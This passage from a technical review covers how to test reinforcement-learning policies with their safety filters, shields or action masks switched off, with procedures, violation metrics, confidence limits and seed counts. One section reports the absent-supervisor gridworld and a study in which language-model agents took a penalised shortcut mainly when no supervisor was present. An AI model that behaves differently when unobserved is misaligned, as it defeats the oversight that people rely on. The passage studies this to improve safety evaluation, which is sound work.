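A row labelled "no filter" may describe a policy that never trained with a filter, or one that lost its filter partway through training and kept learning, as in Carr and colleagues' experiments. It may also describe a policy that lost its filter after training. Only this last case is a filter-off evaluation, and only if the policy is frozen.

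*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) provides an example that is easy to misread. Its policies choose both a control input and how long to hold it before the next update, and longer intervals reduce communication. A safety filter, called a run time assurance system, predicts the next state and switches to a backup controller if the prediction is unsafe. According to the abstract, removing this filter shortens the average interval by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. On a pendulum, the average fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds.

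The ablation disables the filter and its 100-point intervention penalty together, and Haroon and colleagues explain the result by how the filter shapes the policy during training. The "no RTA" policies therefore appear to have trained separately. If so, this is not a filter-off test, because it compares a combined policy with its filter on against a plain policy with no filter. That changes the filter in training, the penalty and the filter at evaluation all at once. The filter acted on only 0.37% of the combined policy's steps on the pendulum and 0.04% on CartPole, which also suggests that the difference arose in training. Switching the filter off might change little, but a single missed correction can cause a crash, so only a run of the combined policy without its filter would show whether it stays safe.

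The same study includes something close to a penalty-only group, whose policies receive an adjustable penalty whenever the prediction is unsafe. On a simulated quadrotor, those policies exceeded the angle threshold on 35.4% of steps, compared with a reported zero for the combined policies. Again, only the combined policies ran with a filter, so the zero is a result for the policy and filter together.

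Method names are also unreliable. Mohnot and colleagues trained their "penalties-only" policies with the filter active, so those policies belong in the combined group here. *BarrierFormer* (2026) uses its own implementation of CBF-RL as a baseline, but keeps the filter on at run time and bases the penalty on the robot's state instead of its proposed action. Its success rates for "CBF-RL" therefore can't be compared with the 92.7% that Yang and colleagues measured with the filter off.

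## Switching the filter off

Researchers switch off a filter to answer three different questions:

- **How safe is the trained policy as it stands?** A filter-off evaluation answers this question.
- **What happens if the policy loses its filter and goes on learning?** The violations then depend both on what the policy already knew and on what it learns afterwards.
- **Can gradual withdrawal produce a policy that is safe alone?** Here the filter acts less and less often during training.

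Further learning and gradual withdrawal are ways of training, and the policies they produce still need a filter-off evaluation.

### The procedure

The test needs two sets of runs that differ only in whether the filter corrects the policy's actions:

1. Freeze the policy, including any statistics that the software updates as it runs. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, used PPO code that rescales each observation by a running mean and variance. If those keep changing, the policy's behaviour changes too, even with fixed weights.
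2. Fix a list of starting states and random seeds for both sets of runs. Give the environment, the policy and the filter separate streams of random numbers. Otherwise, a filter that picks a random safe replacement uses up a number and changes every random event after it.
3. Run every episode with the filter on.
4. Run every episode again, sending the policy's proposals straight to the environment. Keep the motor limits, the control rate, the rules for ending an episode and everything the policy observes.
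5. Compare the logs. In a simulator that repeats exactly, both runs of an episode should be identical until the filter's first intervention. If they differ earlier, something other than the correction has changed.

The filter can keep running in the background during step 4, so that the log shows what it would have corrected, but every mechanism it uses to change the policy's actions has to be disabled. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, the filter searches for a safe action near the one the policy proposes and switches to a fallback policy if the search fails. Disabling only the search could leave the fallback policy in control.

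### What else can disappear with the filter

A safety filter is often an extra layer of code wrapped around the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* uses such a wrapper to supply its mask of allowed actions. Deleting the wrapper may also remove a penalty or one of the policy's inputs, so it is safer to keep the wrapper and have it mark every action as allowed.

A policy may also rely on the filter's state estimate. Carr and colleagues used partially observable grid worlds, in which the agent cannot see its full state. A state estimator uses a model of the grid to list the states the agent could be in. The safety filter, called a shield, needs this list to decide which actions are safe. The policies in the switch-off experiments also took the list as an input and could not run without it, so they still depended on a model of the environment even without the shield.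 An engineer who wants to remove the filter because no such model will be available needs a different test.

Some shields store information about earlier steps. In the water-tank example, the shield has to track how long ago the valve last switched, and a policy that uses this timer as an input will still need it after the shield is removed.

Other policies observe their own previous action, as in one of the games in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026). If this input records the executed action, removing the filter can give it values it never took in training. The agent at the wall, limited to 0.5 metres per second throughout training, might now observe that it just moved at 2.0. The input should keep recording the executed action, because this change is a real consequence of removing the filter.

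The researcher should also remove any other input from the filter that the finished system won't have, but in a separate set of runs, so that the effect of the missing input doesn't get mixed up with the effect of the missing corrections.

### Removing an action mask

Removing a mask changes the probabilities of all actions, including the allowed ones. A policy with a finite list of actions gives each a score, called a logit, and chooses each action with probability proportional to e^score.

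Huang and Ontañón give an example with four actions that all score 1, so each has a probability of 0.25. Masking the third action replaces its score with a huge negative number, and the other three rise to 0.33. If the agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1, the update changes the four scores in proportion to

(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33)

The zero means that experience in this state never lowers the forbidden action's score. Removing the mask makes the action available again with whatever score it has.

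The more actions the mask forbids, the more likely the policy is to pick one of them when the mask is removed. Suppose training has raised the scores of two allowed actions to 5 and left all the forbidden ones at 0. Without the mask, the policy picks an allowed action 95% of the time if there are 14 forbidden ones, but only 34% if there are 574.

Those counts match the smallest and largest maps in an experiment by Huang and Ontañón with μRTS, a simple strategy game. At each step, the agent picks a cell on the map and gives an order to the unit there. Usually only two cells contain a unit it can use, and the mask removes most invalid choices by allowing the agent to pick only those cells. Huang and Ontañón trained PPO agents with the mask, using four seeds per map, and evaluated them without it. Games lasted at most 200 steps.

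| Map | Return with mask | Return without mask | Invalid units chosen per game, without mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

The agents kept 43% to 84% of their return without the mask, and Huang and Ontañón conclude that they still behave usefully. But an invalid choice in this game only wastes a step. Even the best of these agents made 64 invalid choices per game, which would be 64 safety violations if the mask had been blocking unsafe actions.

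On the smallest map, agents trained without a mask but with a penalty of 0.01 per invalid action did better, earning the full 40 points with almost no invalid actions. On the larger maps, penalised agents earned at most 1 point, so training with the mask was more useful there, even for agents whose mask was later removed.

Zabounidis and colleagues report a much larger drop in return. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, one type of mask-trained agent scored 45.6 with the correct mask and −0.9 without it. In a simpler game of corridors and doors, its return fell from 1.0 to 0.3. They attribute the drop to the network's internal features, which were very similar in states where an action was allowed and states where it was forbidden. The mask already made that distinction during training, so the network didn't need to learn it.

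It is unclear how much of this collapse comes from removing the masks alone. According to the text, the masks were removed, but according to the results table, the agents used masks predicted by the network, even though these agents had never learned to predict them. Craftax deducts 0.1 for each health point lost, so an agent that lost nine points and achieved nothing would score −0.9. An agent free to choose any action would probably achieve something by luck, so a bad substitute mask may have contributed to the collapse.

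When Zabounidis and colleagues trained the network to predict the mask, the agent scored 43.2 in Craftax using its own predictions in place of the true mask. A predicted mask is useful when the true one is unavailable at run time, but it is still a filter, so the result doesn't show that the policy would avoid forbidden actions without one.

The masks in both studies mostly enforce game rules, although the one in Craftax also stops the agent from walking into lava. The results still count against Scarbro and colleagues' view that a shield can be discarded once the agent has learned an optimal policy.

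Masking also complicates the use of matching random numbers. In the four-action example, a random number of 0.3 would typically select the second action without the mask and the first action with it, so the runs separate even though both actions are allowed. To avoid this, the software can draw a random noise value for each action, add it to that action's score in both runs, and pick the action with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this method reproduces the policy's probabilities, and the runs separate only when the unmasked policy picks a forbidden action.

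### Sampled and average actions

Many policies sample their actions at random during training. Afterwards, they can either keep sampling or always take the average or most probable action, and this choice can decide the result of the test. Suppose the agent at the wall proposes a speed of 0.45 metres per second on average, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The average is below the limit of 0.5, but 31% of sampled proposals exceed it. Similarly, a policy that gives a forbidden action a 1% probability at every step would never take it if it always chose the most probable action, but with sampling it has a 63% chance of taking it at least once in 100 steps.

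Removing the randomness can also make a policy worse. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which an opponent hides a reward in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent not to choose. An agent trained with Rainbow, a variant of deep Q-learning, learned to walk into a wall until random exploration moved it left or right. This worked reasonably well at first but failed once exploration became rare.

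In the main test, the policy should choose actions as it will in the finished system, both with the filter on and with it off. Using sampled actions in one condition and average actions in the other would change how actions are chosen as well as whether the filter is on.

### Policies that can tell whether the filter is on

A policy may have an input that reveals whether the filter is active, such as a status flag or the mask itself. Leike and colleagues built a grid world in 2017 to study a related problem, which they called the absent supervisor. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. A short route crosses a marked tile and a long route goes around it. In half of all episodes a supervisor is present, and stepping on the tile then costs 30 points. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger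 Signals* (2026) gives payoffs for the two routes:

| Route | Supervisor present | Supervisor absent |
|---|---|---|
| Short, across the tile | 17 | 47 |
| Long, around the tile | 41 | 41 |

The designers want the agent to take the long route every time, so they also keep a hidden score that always deducts the 30 points for the short route. Both algorithms they tested, A2C and Rainbow, learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent.

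Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the experiment with language models. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task, averaged 28.1 points on the visible score and 13.4 on the hidden one. A smaller, 14-billion-parameter model averaged about 40 and 25 after reinforcement learning, in a run that had not fully converged. Both gaps are about 15 points, which suggests that both models crossed the tile in nearly every unsupervised episode. But with the payoffs above, an agent that always took the short route would average only 32 on the visible score. The trained model must therefore have learned to behave differently when the supervisor was there, taking the long route in most supervised episodes.

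These agents trained both with and without supervision, and the reward favoured a different route in each case. A policy whose filter was always on during training had no chance to learn a separate behaviour for when it is off, but an unfamiliar value of the status flag could still change its actions unpredictably. If the filter was sometimes off during training, the policy could have learned two behaviours, as in the grid world. The researcher can measure the flag's effect by doing the filter-off runs twice, once with the flag at its training value and once with it showing that the filter is off.

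### Removal followed by further learning

Carr and colleagues trained agents for 5,000 episodes in each of six grid worlds. They used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. The tasks included crossing a grid without running out of fuel, avoiding patrolling robots and finding a way through hidden traps. The researchers removed the shield from some agents suddenly after 1,000 episodes, and from others gradually.

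| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

The caption calls these figures violations "per episode", but it also states that an episode can have at most one. The figures for learning must therefore be the number of episodes with a violation out of 5,000, averaged over the six grid worlds. On this reading, agents with no shield had a violation in 63% of learning episodes.

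The number of episodes covered by the last column is less certain. Its figures can't come from the regular evaluations during training, because those ran ten episodes after every 100 training episodes, only 500 in total. If the column also covers 5,000 episodes, as the caption suggests, the violation rates after learning were 20% with no shield, 10% after sudden switch-off and 0.1% after gradual switch-off.

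The shield prevented all violations in the first 1,000 episodes, so the sudden group's 1,867 violations all came in the last 4,000, a rate of 47%. Even if the agents with no shield had a violation in every one of their first 1,000 episodes, they would still have had 2,153 in the last 4,000, or 54%. Starting with a shield therefore still helped somewhat after it was removed.

Shielded agents may have had that advantage partly because they learned the task better. In the "Evade" grid world, an agent moving at random reaches the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. Shielded agents therefore find the reward sooner, and Carr and colleagues say this is why these agents kept performing better after the shield was removed.

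The agents kept learning after the shield was switched off, so these rates don't show how safe they were at that moment. An average of 47% could come from an agent that had violations in 84% of episodes at first and improved steadily to 10%, or from one that stayed at 47% throughout. Freezing a copy of each policy at episode 1,000 and running it without the shield would have distinguished these cases.

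The average over six tasks also hides differences between them. In Evade, the shield often blocked nothing, and the collisions it did prevent were unlikely to happen anyway. In Avoid, an unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner that the patrolling robots couldn't reach. It was safe but never got to its goal.

### Gradual withdrawal as a training method

Withdrawing the shield gradually exposes the agent to the consequences of some unsafe actions while the shield still blocks most of them. Suppose the shield is active on each step with probability 0.9, and the agent proposes ten unsafe actions in an episode. At least one gets through in 65% of such episodes, and the agent can then receive the negative reward that the shield would have prevented.

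The count of 27 violations during learning may be low because the agents learned from very few mistakes, which is plausible given that three of the grid worlds deduct 1,000 points for a violation. Or the shield may have stayed active for much of the remaining training. Carr and colleagues say only that they reduce p, the probability that the shield acts, from 1 to 0 by a rate α, so it is unclear how quickly the shield was withdrawn. The 5 violations after learning are strong evidence for the method if p had reached exactly 0 by then; otherwise, the shield was still providing some of the safety.

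A shield can also be phased in. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, used a shield that relies on a model the agent learns from experience. Early in training, the model may wrongly mark safe states as unsafe, which stops the agent from exploring them. In one grid world, they left the shield off for the first 10 episodes, then used it in every third episode, then in every second, and in every episode after the 30th. Agents trained this way earned more reward in the first 100 episodes than agents shielded from the start. The shield stayed on in testing, so the experiment doesn't show how safe the policy is without it.

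*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* trains a policy from the outset to run without a filter. A neural network learns to imitate examples of driving, and after each imitation step, several more steps move its actions towards the nearest safe ones. In a racing task, the trained network drove without a filter and had violations in 1% of episodes, compared with 15% for ordinary imitation at the same lap time. Training with a penalty for unsafe actions, at its best weight, led to violations in about six times as many episodes as the new method. These results directly measure how a policy behaves without a filter, although this policy learned from examples and not from rewards.

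## Counting violations and allowing for chance

With the filter off, the docking policies with the fewest speed violations per episode were the worst of three groups in Hamilton and colleagues' study. They broke the speed limit about 18 times per episode, compared with 132 and 155 times for the other two groups, but their episodes lasted only 18 steps, so they were speeding on practically every step.

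### Five measures

In the table, c_t is again the cost of step t, and h is the function of the state that is negative outside the safe set.

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes with a violation | episodes with at least one violating step ÷ all episodes | how long and how severe the violations are |
| Violations per step | violating steps ÷ all steps | whether they fall in many episodes or a few |
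| Time to first violation | steps before the first violating one | everything that happens afterwards |
| Summed cost | c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T, sometimes weighted by severity | whether the total comes from one bad violation or many slight ones |
| Depth | the largest value of −h in the episode | how often the policy breaks the constraint |

The share of episodes with a violation suits constraints that a system can break only once, such as avoiding a crash, while violations per step suit constraints that it can break and then satisfy again, such as a speed limit. Raw step counts depend on the control rate. Ten seconds of speeding counts as 10 violations at one decision per second and 100 at ten decisions per second.

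Time to first violation is hard to summarize when some episodes have no violation. In the pendulum task, an episode ends when the pendulum leans too far or after 200 steps, so its length is the time to first violation, capped at 200. PPO policies that stored executed actions averaged 65 steps, with any pendulum still upright at the end counted as a violation at step 200. Leaving those episodes out would make the policies look worse than they are. It is clearer to report the share of episodes still free of violations after, say, 50, 100 and 200 steps.

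### The docking policies recounted

The next table covers PPO policies in two-dimensional docking, evaluated without a filter. The filtered groups had trained with the explicit simplex filter.

| Training set-up | Violations per episode | Steps per episode | Steps in violation | Episodes docked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, corrected action | 18.07 | 18.09 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Filter, no penalty | 154.9 | 230.3 | 67% | 83% |
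| No filter | 132.1 | 261.0 | 51% | 47% |
| Filter, intervention penalty | 1.2 | 703.5 | 0.18% | 89% |
| No filter, violation penalty | 1.1 | 758.7 | 0.15% | 68% |

The corrected-action policies have the highest rate of violations per step. Their raw counts are far lower than those of the next two groups because their episodes end quickly, which leaves little time for violations to add up.

Each percentage is the average number of violations per episode divided by the average number of steps per episode. This equals the share of all steps that broke the limit, so long episodes count more than short ones. For example, if one episode has 10 steps, all in violation, and another has 990 steps with none, this method gives 1%, while averaging the two episodes' rates gives 50%. The two methods could differ considerably for the unfiltered group, whose episode lengths have a mean of 261 steps and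 a standard deviation of 256. Calculating the difference would require data from the individual episodes.

A low rate per step can also go with a high rate per episode. The policies trained with an intervention penalty averaged 1.245 violations, with a standard deviation of 2.25 across episodes. For any count X that cannot be negative,

share of episodes with X > 0 ≥ (mean of X)² / (mean of X²)

The mean of X² is 1.245² + 2.25², or about 6.6, so at least 23% of episodes included some speeding. These policies are among the best in the study and obeyed the limit on 99.8% of steps, but under a rule that allows no violations, they would fail in at least that share of episodes.

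Summed penalties do not distinguish many small violations from a few large ones. In evaluation, each violating step was penalised 0.1 points plus 0.1 for every metre per second above the limit. Subtracting the rewards for approaching and docking from the average return leaves speeding penalties of roughly 20 points for the unfiltered group, 20 for the no-penalty group and 22 for the corrected-action group. Divided by the number of violating steps, these nearly equal totals imply an average excess of about 0.3 metres per second for the no-penalty group, 0.5 for the unfiltered group and 11 for the corrected-action group. The limit is about 0.61 metres per second at the edge of the task area, 200 metres out, and lower closer in, so the corrected-action policies were flying at roughly twenty times the permitted speed.

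### Crossing a margin and causing harm

The no-penalty policies broke the speed limit on most steps but still docked in 83% of episodes, so they usually slowed down in time. Their crash rate was at most 17%, and may have been lower, because failures to dock also include drifting out of bounds and running out of time. Crashes and speed-limit violations need separate counts because an engineer concerned about crashes would judge these policies very differently from one concerned about the speed limit.

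If the filter uses a barrier function, testers can compute both counts from the function's value, h. In the filter that Gadipudi and colleagues use, h is zero at the edge of the safety margin and falls to −ρ at contact, where ρ is the margin's width in metres. Reporting the lowest h in each episode also shows how close the policy came to harm, which a collision count does not show.

Their flights with small quadrotors show how much the choice matters. The obstacles were stacks of buckets with a 16-centimetre radius, but the policy treated each as a circle with a 30-centimetre radius, to allow for the drone's size and for tracking errors. In 4 of 18 flights, a drone's safety disc entered one of these circles, but no propeller came within 3 centimetres of a bucket. The only physical contact was between two drones, in one flight.

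### Success rates and intervention counts are poor substitutes

Hamilton and colleagues consider a policy dependent on its filter if its return and task success drop sharply when the filter is removed. By that test, the no-penalty policies in the table are independent, because their success rate fell only from 85.3% to 83.2% without the filter and their return rose. But without the filter they were speeding on two thirds of their steps. They had also been speeding with the filter on, so removing it did not reduce safety much. A reader could not detect the speeding in either case from the success rates alone.

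Policies trained with the explicit ASIF filter and an intervention penalty did become less safe when the filter was removed. With the filter on, their average return implies at most about two violating steps per episode. Without it, they averaged 153, or 39% of all steps. Their docking rate fell only from 93% to 80%.

Intervention counts can't replace a filter-off run, though they are easy to get from any filtered run. Results for SAC policies from the same docking task show why. Each entry gives the average per episode, followed by the share of steps.

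| Training set-up | Interventions, filter on | Violations, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, no penalty | 148 (16%) | 398 (62%) |
| Filter, corrected action | 199 (22%) | 295 (50%) |
| No filter | 129 (13%) | 375 (40%) |
| Filter, intervention penalty | 25 (3%) | 59 (6%) |
| No filter, violation penalty | 11 (1%) | 18 (2%) |

Intervention rates separate the penalised policies from the others, but they can differ widely from violation rates without the filter. The filter corrected the no-penalty policies on only 16% of steps, and without it they broke the limit on 62%. Such a gap is possible because one correction by a backup controller can slow the craft enough to prevent a long run of violations. The no-penalty policies also had the most violations, even though the corrected-action policies needed the most interventions.

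The number of times a policy triggers its filter can be much higher or lower than the number of violations it commits without the filter. PPO policies trained in 2D with a violation penalty and no filter triggered the explicit ASIF filter on 135 steps per episode, but committed only 1.2 violations without it. An ASIF filter corrects actions well before the limit, and most of those actions would have done no harm. In 3D docking, SAC policies trained with the same penalty triggered the implicit simplex filter 0.1 times per episode and broke the limit 18 times without it. Their return was −1.78 in both cases, which suggests that they were also speeding with the filter on and that it did not correct them.

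### Policies that are safe because they do nothing

Without a filter, the SAC policies in the last row of the table obeyed the speed limit on 98% of steps but docked in only 0.5% of episodes. Most of their episodes ran for the full 1,000 steps without the craft docking. Every safety figure should therefore appear beside the task success rate from the same episodes.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal, exceeds a budget for summed cost, or does both. This prevents a policy from looking safe by ending its episodes early. One of the paper's policies, which drove a simulated car, failed the task in 10.1% of episodes and exceeded the safety budget in 3.7%, for a combined failure rate of 13.7%. The two kinds of failure therefore hardly ever occurred in the same episode, and either figure alone would have understated the problem.

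A combined rate doesn't show which kind of failure occurred, so a report should give all three rates. The safety failure rate also depends on the budget. GS and colleagues set it at 100, so if each violating step adds 1 to the total, an episode with 100 of them still counts as safe. One policy, for a four-legged robot with a speed limit, had no safety failures in 10,000 episodes. This means it never exceeded the budget, but it may still have exceeded the speed limit.

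### What a count of zero rules out

A policy with a true violation rate of p per episode gets through n independent episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true violation rate were any higher, a run with no violations would have been unlikely. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended 3/n as an approximate upper limit for surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The approximation works well for n above 30.

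| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,800 | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The rule can also be used in reverse to work out how many episodes a test needs. Showing that fewer than one episode in 1,000 has a violation requires about 3,000 episodes without one.

If there are a few violations, the Clopper–Pearson method, which GS and colleagues use, gives the corresponding upper limit. This is the violation rate at which the chance of seeing so few violations falls to 5%. One violation in 300 episodes gives an upper limit of 1.6%, and three in 100 give 7.6%. The textbook method of adding and subtracting two standard errors is unreliable when violations are few. With none, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval would run from 0% to 0%.

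These limits assume that episodes are independent, so each needs its own randomly drawn starting state and noise. If neither the simulator nor the policy has any randomness, 100 runs from the same starting state produce identical episodes and count as one. Steps within an episode aren't independent, because a craft that is speeding at one step will usually be speeding at the next. 1,000 steps from one episode therefore contain much less information than one step from each of 1,000 episodes.

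The limit also applies only to the mix of situations tested. The 1,800 collision-free episodes that Gadipudi and colleagues report come from six settings with 300 episodes each, and two of those settings have only one robot, so there is no other robot to hit. The 0.17% limit is on the average rate across all six settings, while the limit for any one setting, including the hardest, is 1%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the detection was, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. The same questions apply to collision counts in simulation. A simulator that checks for contact only at the end of each 0.05-second step could miss a brief graze in between. An episode in Gadipudi and colleagues' simulation lasts at most 50 seconds, so an hour of continuous operation is equivalent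 to at least 72 episodes. Zero collisions in 1,800 episodes cannot rule out a collision rate of 0.17% per episode, which would mean about an 11% chance of a collision within that hour.

Testing a policy under more conditions raises the chance that at least one of the limits is wrong. GS and colleagues test each policy under nine noise settings and want 90% confidence that all nine limits are correct. They divide the permitted 10% chance of error by nine, so each limit has a confidence level of 98.9% and is slightly higher than it would be at 90%. They accept or reject a policy based on its upper limit, not its observed rate. One car policy failed in 4.6% of episodes, below their threshold of 5%, but they rejected it because its upper limit was 5.1%.

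### Many episodes, few training runs

Running more episodes gives a more precise estimate of how safe one trained policy is. Estimating how reliably the training method produces safe policies requires training with multiple seeds, no matter how many episodes each policy is tested on.

The zero-count formula also works for seeds. The 1,800 episodes come from 18 trained policies, and each passed the test by having no collisions in 100 episodes. The upper limit on the share of training runs that would fail this test is 1 − 0.05^(1/18), or 15%. For a single setting, with three seeds, it is 63%. GS and colleagues trained one policy for each task and algorithm. Their 10,000 episodes are strong evidence about that policy, but one passing seed rules out only a failure rate above 95% for the method that produced it. That suits their study, which is about testing a finished policy from an outside supplier,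 but an engineer who retrains such a policy has to test the new one from the beginning.

The same distinction affects error bars. If m training runs have n episodes each, the variance of the overall average is

σ_s²/m + σ_e²/(mn)

where σ_s is the spread of the true rates between seeds and σ_e the spread between episodes of the same policy. Extra episodes shrink only the second term.

In Hamilton and colleagues' docking study, m is 10 and n is 100. With the filter removed, the no-penalty policies docked in 83.2% of episodes, compared with 47.4% for policies trained without a filter. If all ten seeds in each group are equally good, this 35.8-point gap has a standard error of 2.0 points. The gap is then 18 standard errors, which chance could not plausibly produce. At the other extreme, if each policy either always docks or never docks, each group amounts to only ten observations and the standard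 error is about 20 points. The gap is then 1.8 standard errors. The published spreads pool all 1,000 episodes in each group, so only separate results for each seed could show which case is closer to the truth.

Reinforcement learning results are known to vary widely between seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs of one algorithm on the HalfCheetah robot, identical except for their seeds. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five, and a standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). A comparison with five seeds per method can therefore show a significant difference even when the methods are the same.

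Later work on robot arms found that how much results vary between training seeds depends on the method. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares four kinds of policy that learn from human examples, and tests some of the trained policies more than once. It doesn't involve a safety filter, but the measurement problem is the same. For one kind, called ACT, the seeds differed no more than repeated tests of one policy would. For another, SmolVLA, the seeds did differ, mainly in whether the arm started moving at all, which matters because an arm that never moves would record no violations in a safety test.

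Results can also vary noticeably between repeated tests of the same policies. Gadipudi and colleagues tested one variant of their method twice with 16 robots, using the same three trained policies and 300 episodes each time. The collision rate was 2.0% in one test and 0.7% in the other, or 6 collisions against 2. Chance could easily produce this threefold difference.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

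Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of seeds before an experiment. Let δ be the smallest difference worth detecting and σ the standard deviation between seeds. For a real difference of δ to have an 80% chance of showing up as significant at the 5% level, each group needs about

15.7 σ²/δ²

seeds. Halving the difference quadruples the number. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning as a further stage of training for existing models, gives 16 seeds per group for a 5-point difference, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. These numbers fit the formula with a σ of 5 points. The guide warns against using the wobble between successive checkpoints of one run as σ, since that measures something else.

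Filter-off results can vary far more than that. If each docking policy either always docks or never does, σ is about 44 points, and detecting a 36-point gap takes about 24 seeds per group. Hamilton and colleagues used ten, which was more than many studies used at the time. The formula also assumes that results roughly follow a bell curve, which a mixture of very good and very bad seeds clearly does not. Colas and colleagues show that when this assumption fails, a test's actual error rate can differ from its nominal rate.

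### Comparing two policies on the same episodes

The CBF-RL ablation found that a policy trained with a filter and a penalty succeeded in 92.7% of 1,000 environments without the filter, and one trained with the penalty alone in 91.9%. If each policy faced its own random environments, the standard error of the 0.8-point gap is

√(0.927 × 0.073/1000 + 0.919 × 0.081/1000) = 0.012

or 1.2 points. A 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −1.5 to 3.1 points, so the filter may have helped a little, done nothing or done slight harm. When Yang and colleagues disturbed the robot's motion, the gap was 4.1 points with a standard error of 1.4. The choice of environments is unlikely to explain a gap that large, though the luck of a single training run still could.

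Running both policies in the same environments can make the comparison more precise. Some environments are hard for any policy, and a paired comparison stops them from counting as a difference between the two. In general,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

so pairing helps when the two results tend to rise and fall together, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) proves for simulations in which the random seed determines the whole course of learning.

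Suppose the two CBF-RL policies had faced the same 1,000 environments, and that 60 of them defeated both. The combined policy failed in 73 environments and the penalty-only policy in 81, so 13 defeated only the first and 21 only the second. If b and c are these two numbers and n is 1,000, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 0.0058

or 0.6 points, half the unpaired figure. The gap would still be only 1.4 standard errors, but 1,000 paired environments would have done the work of about 4,000 unpaired ones.

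The filter-on and filter-off runs of the same policy share their starting states, so they are paired. The useful counts are the episodes that were safe only with the filter and those that were safe only without it. The second count is usually close to zero, but it can be higher because a filter can steer a robot away from one obstacle and into a dangerous position that the filter's model classifies as safe.

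Researchers can also pair training runs by giving each set-up the same list of seeds, which takes little effort but has an uncertain benefit. A shared seed gives two policies the same initial weights, but their training data begin to differ once the filter changes an executed action. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, ACT policies with the same seed shared their initial weights across five sizes of training set. The evidence that some seeds were consistently better was weak (p = 0.03 on one set of test positions and 0.07 on all of them), so pairing by seed would probably have helped little. If the paired results are uncorrelated, pairing does little harm but doesn't reduce the number of seeds needed.

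### When a test finds no difference

Suppose a policy has no violations in 100 episodes with its filter on and three in 100 with it off. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.25, so the difference is not significant. This does not show that the policy is as safe without the filter, because 100 episodes are too few to tell. The true filter-off rate could be as high as 7.6%. A smaller experiment would have been even more likely to find no significant difference.

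To support a claim of equal safety, the researcher has to choose in advance how large an increase in the violation rate would be acceptable, and then show that the true increase is probably smaller. If the acceptable increase is 1 percentage point, the upper end of the interval for the difference must lie below 1 point. With a true violation rate of 2% in both conditions and no pairing, an 80% chance of showing this requires about 2,400 episodes with the filter and 2,400 without it. If the filter prevents every violation, the increase equals the filter-off rate, and the limits for single counts apply. In that case, a policy that completes 300 filter-off episodes without a violation just meets the 1-point standard, but a single violation would raise the upper limit to 1.6% and make the result inconclusive.

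## Testing states that filtered training left out

If every test episode starts where the training episodes started, a policy can pass the test and still fail in states that its filter never let it reach. Gadipudi and colleagues trained some policies with implicit Q-learning alone. With the filter off, those policies collided in 8% of episodes with three robots and in every episode with sixteen.

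### How small errors lead to unfamiliar states

Research on imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions, explains the basic mechanism. Suppose the policy picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. If mistakes had no effect on later states, an episode of T steps would contain about Tε mistakes. But one mistake can take the policy into a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and may get every remaining action wrong. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst case of T²ε mistakes. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

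Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, such as speeds and forces. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic copy of an expert can make errors that grow exponentially with episode length, even in a system that damps small disturbances. They also prove that simple copying avoids this problem if the expert's data are spread widely enough.

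A safety filter keeps some states out of the training data, as in the earlier wall example. The imitation-learning results apply only loosely here, because a reinforcement-learning policy also learns from rewards, but they suggest the same remedy of collecting data in the missing states.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner's policy runs, an expert gives the right action for each state the learner visits, and the learner trains on those answers. The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to T, if the expert can recover quickly from the learner's errors. The drawback for robots is that the learner has to make its mistakes in the real world.

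### Imitating the filter near collisions

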